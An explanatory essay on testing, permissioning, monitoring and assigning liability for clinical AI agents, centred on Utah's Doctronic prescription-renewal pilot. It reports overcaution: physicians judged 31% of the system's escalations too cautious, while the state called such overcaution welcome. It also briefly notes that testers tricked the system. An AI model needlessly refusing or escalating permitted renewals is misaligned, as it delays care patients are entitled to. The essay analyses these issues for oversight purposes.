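The hospital should look at the individual cases before it concludes that the new version is better. The new version might have got 30 cases right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time, so the higher average is weak evidence of an improvement. The 20 new failures matter more. If the new version orders a CT scan before the pregnancy test in three of them, the hospital should fix that or keep the old model, whatever the average.

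The new model may also do badly only because engineers wrote the prompt for the old one. They can adapt the prompt, but that creates another configuration, so they have to run the 500 cases again.

The new version then starts under supervision, and the hospital decides in advance when it would roll back. If doctors corrected 5% of the old version's drafts, the hospital would expect about ten corrections in the new version's first 200. It could restore the old version if there are 18 or more, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the new version were no worse. But if the true rate had doubled to 10%, this rule would miss the problem almost three times in ten. A single order for the wrong patient should trigger a rollback regardless of the count. Someone also has to recheck a sample of the drafts that doctors approved.

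A hospital can roll back an update only if the old version still exists. A hospital that rents its model over the internet depends on the supplier to keep the old version running, while one that runs an open model on its own computers can store a copy. Rolling back doesn't undo treatment already given, such as a dose of an antibiotic, so a new version should probably start with fewer permissions than the old one had.

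### Permission to read, draft, order and send

| Action | Example | Can someone undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the woman's allergy list | No, if the agent had no business reading it | Limit access to the department's current patients and log every search |
| Draft | Write a note or prepare an order | Yes, until a doctor signs it | Label the draft as the agent's work |
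| Order | Request an ultrasound | Only until staff carry it out | Require approval, or allow only orders on a short list |
| Send | Tell the patient that she can go home | Rarely | Require approval, or limit the agent to messages that a clinician has already written |

An agent's permissions shouldn't depend only on the type of action. Sending a reassuring message to a patient with a twisted ovary could do more harm than ordering a pregnancy test, even though the message is only text. Permissions therefore also need limits on content, such as which drugs the agent may prescribe and for which patients. The harness has to enforce these limits because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt.

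Utah's pilots use limits of this kind. The company Legion has approval for an agent that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agent can't change a dose or prescribe antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's first and best-documented pilot, which uses a system from the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Utah officials called it the first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (Medical Economics, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

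A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label, which the system compares with prescription records from the Surescripts network. She then answers questions about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. If the system finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. It may renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, and it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

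| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The first phase covers 250 patients across all classes of drug. If physicians found no dangerous errors in those patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If only ten of the patients took a particular drug, the rate for that drug could be as high as 26%, and physicians might never see a rarely used drug in this phase.

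The phases also count patients from the launch, and the count does not restart when the system changes. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, mentions regular updates to the safety parameters and training that uses clinical outcomes, but no clause requires the company to return to phase 1 when it changes the model. If it replaced the model after the 1,250th patient, physicians might check only one in twenty of the new model's renewals from its first day. The state could prevent this because it can impose further safeguards or end the agreement at any time, but it would have to know about the change and consider it important.

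The evidence from before the launch also came from a different configuration. The proposal cites a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company's AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug.

### The first five months

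Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of all recommended renewals.

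That 97% is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the AI's score but never lower it. In a fair test, two physicians would independently review the same random sample. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that it hadn't asked about.

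Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages imply 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would have held back about 65 of them, including about 22 that the second physician would not have approved either. Without a prior review, all 720 would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most of the disputed renewals were probably harmless. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

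The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the 91% agreement figure would not apply to the new configuration. The state seems less eager to make this change. Its AI office called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

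### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected before these results came out. In a letter of April 20, it wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. It argued that each refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards.

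The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for phase 1, but it doesn't help with phase 3, where the board's objection is strongest.

The missing health record is a harder problem. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it may not show that the patient's kidneys have since got worse. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is where Doctronic works. They still recommended that the company encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. A requirement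 would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of adults in Utah. The officials also noted that pharmacists in most states can already issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

Their other argument, that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, is weaker. In the same memo, they proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory values before the release of three drugs that prevent blood clots. They also wanted a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. All five drugs were on the original list.

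The criticism changed the pilot. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that the State of Utah later showed the board, lists an independent evaluation, stricter requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

Utah has gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from treatment pathways the company approved in advance. This seems a reasonable way to begin for a low-risk condition.

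### Federal and European rules

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device, whether it needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

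Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the rules on medical devices, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. An agent that only drafts orders might qualify, but one that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without a doctor's involvement has a much weaker case for exemption.

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers of software that counts as a device to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act, in its original 2024 form, took a similar approach. It required a new assessment for a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but did not treat a change as substantial if the provider had planned and documented it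 at the first assessment.

Such a plan suits a program that reads one kind of scan and retrains on more of them. It is harder to write for an agent whose supplier replaces the whole model, because nobody can describe the new model's behaviour in advance. The plan could instead specify the tests any new model has to pass, like the 500 cases in the example above. Whether that is enough depends on how well the test cases cover the dangers.

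Another option is to license an AI system like a doctor. Utah's slides include this idea, with training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" under state supervision. But unlike a doctor, an agent can change overnight if a company replaces its model, so its licence would have to lapse, at least partly, after a large change. Oversight throughout the system's life, which the slides list as a separate option, fits agents better. It includes checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

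The American Medical Association has also moved towards judging agents by evidence. Its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes the position members adopted at the 2026 annual meeting, that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the association's October framework for agentic AI requires agents to earn clinical authority through evidence and sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. The two positions are at least in tension, because an agent can't earn authority under a rule that permanently forbids it to decide anything.

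### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals may do little to collect that evidence once a system is running. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live, but the review shows only that the studies didn't report any. Although researchers often write their papers too early to describe routine monitoring, the absence of such a mechanism from all 12 studies is still a bad sign.

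Monitoring by sample, as in phase 3 of the Doctronic pilot, can easily miss rare problems. If a model update causes ten harmful renewals in a month, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise the error. Reviewing every renewal for a few weeks after each change, and fewer later, would make better use of the same physicians' time, as would selecting more renewals of high-risk drugs.

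Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns about, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to a physician. These reports can reveal a rare harm that the sample missed, but only if someone connects the harm to the renewal, and a patient who faints at home may never suspect her blood pressure tablets.

### What a trace must record

Once someone notices an error, the hospital needs to find out where it began. Suppose the woman with appendicitis reacts badly to her antibiotic and turns out to have a known allergy.

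| Part | What the trace must contain | What would point to this part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The allergy entries at that moment, with dates | Nobody had recorded the allergy |
| Tool | The exact search and the full reply | A correct search returned an empty list, although the allergy was in the record |
| Model | The complete input and output | The allergy was in the input, and the model proposed the drug anyway |
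| Workflow | The steps and rules in force | No rule required an allergy search before an antibiotic order |
| Reviewer | What the doctor saw, for how long, and what she changed | The screen showed the allergy, and she approved the order |

The trace also has to record the configuration, including the model version, the prompt and the edition of each guideline, because nobody can rerun the case without it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log "every decision point", which is useful, but a log of decisions alone may not show what a search failed to return.

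If engineers have a full trace and the model used at the time is still available, they can replay the case and change one thing at a time. They might run it 20 times with the original allergy list and 20 times with a corrected one. If the agent orders the antibiotic in 18 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the missing entry influenced the order.

Replaying a case may show that any of several changes would have prevented the harm, such as correcting the record, adding a rule that blocks the order, or having a doctor ask about allergies. The trace can then show what each part of the system did, but not which part should have prevented the harm.

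### Responsibility when no single part failed

Suppose instead that the allergy was in the record, but the model misspelled a search term and the hospital's server, as designed, returned an empty list. The harness displayed "no allergies found", and the doctor approved the antibiotic. The misspelling was a small mistake that a different server would have caught. It led to harm only in combination with the server's empty list, the harness's message and the doctor's approval.

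By tradition, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. This gives patients someone to hold to account and gives doctors a reason to check, but it is harsh on a doctor who could not have known that the search had failed. In Utah, the link between prescribing and responsibility is weaker, because the agreement protects a physician from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient.

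In their memo, Utah's officials argued that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment and should face the same liability as a doctor. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives only action by the licensing authorities, so an injured patient can still sue.

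It isn't clear who would win. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. A patient would still have to prove her case, but insurance makes her more likely to be paid if she wins.

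A sensible rule would place responsibility for a combination of components on whoever chose it and could have tested it. Doctronic built the renewal system and decides when to change it, so it would be responsible for most failures, though not for one caused by an allergy that a family doctor never recorded. A hospital that buys a model from one company and a harness from another would be responsible for how they work together, unless a supplier changed its part without telling the hospital. Contracts would therefore need to require notice of every model change.

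It is less clear how the rule applies to regulators. Utah approved the Doctronic configuration and can demand changes or shut the pilot down, but the company has agreed to cover the state's AI office and licensing division against claims arising from the pilot.
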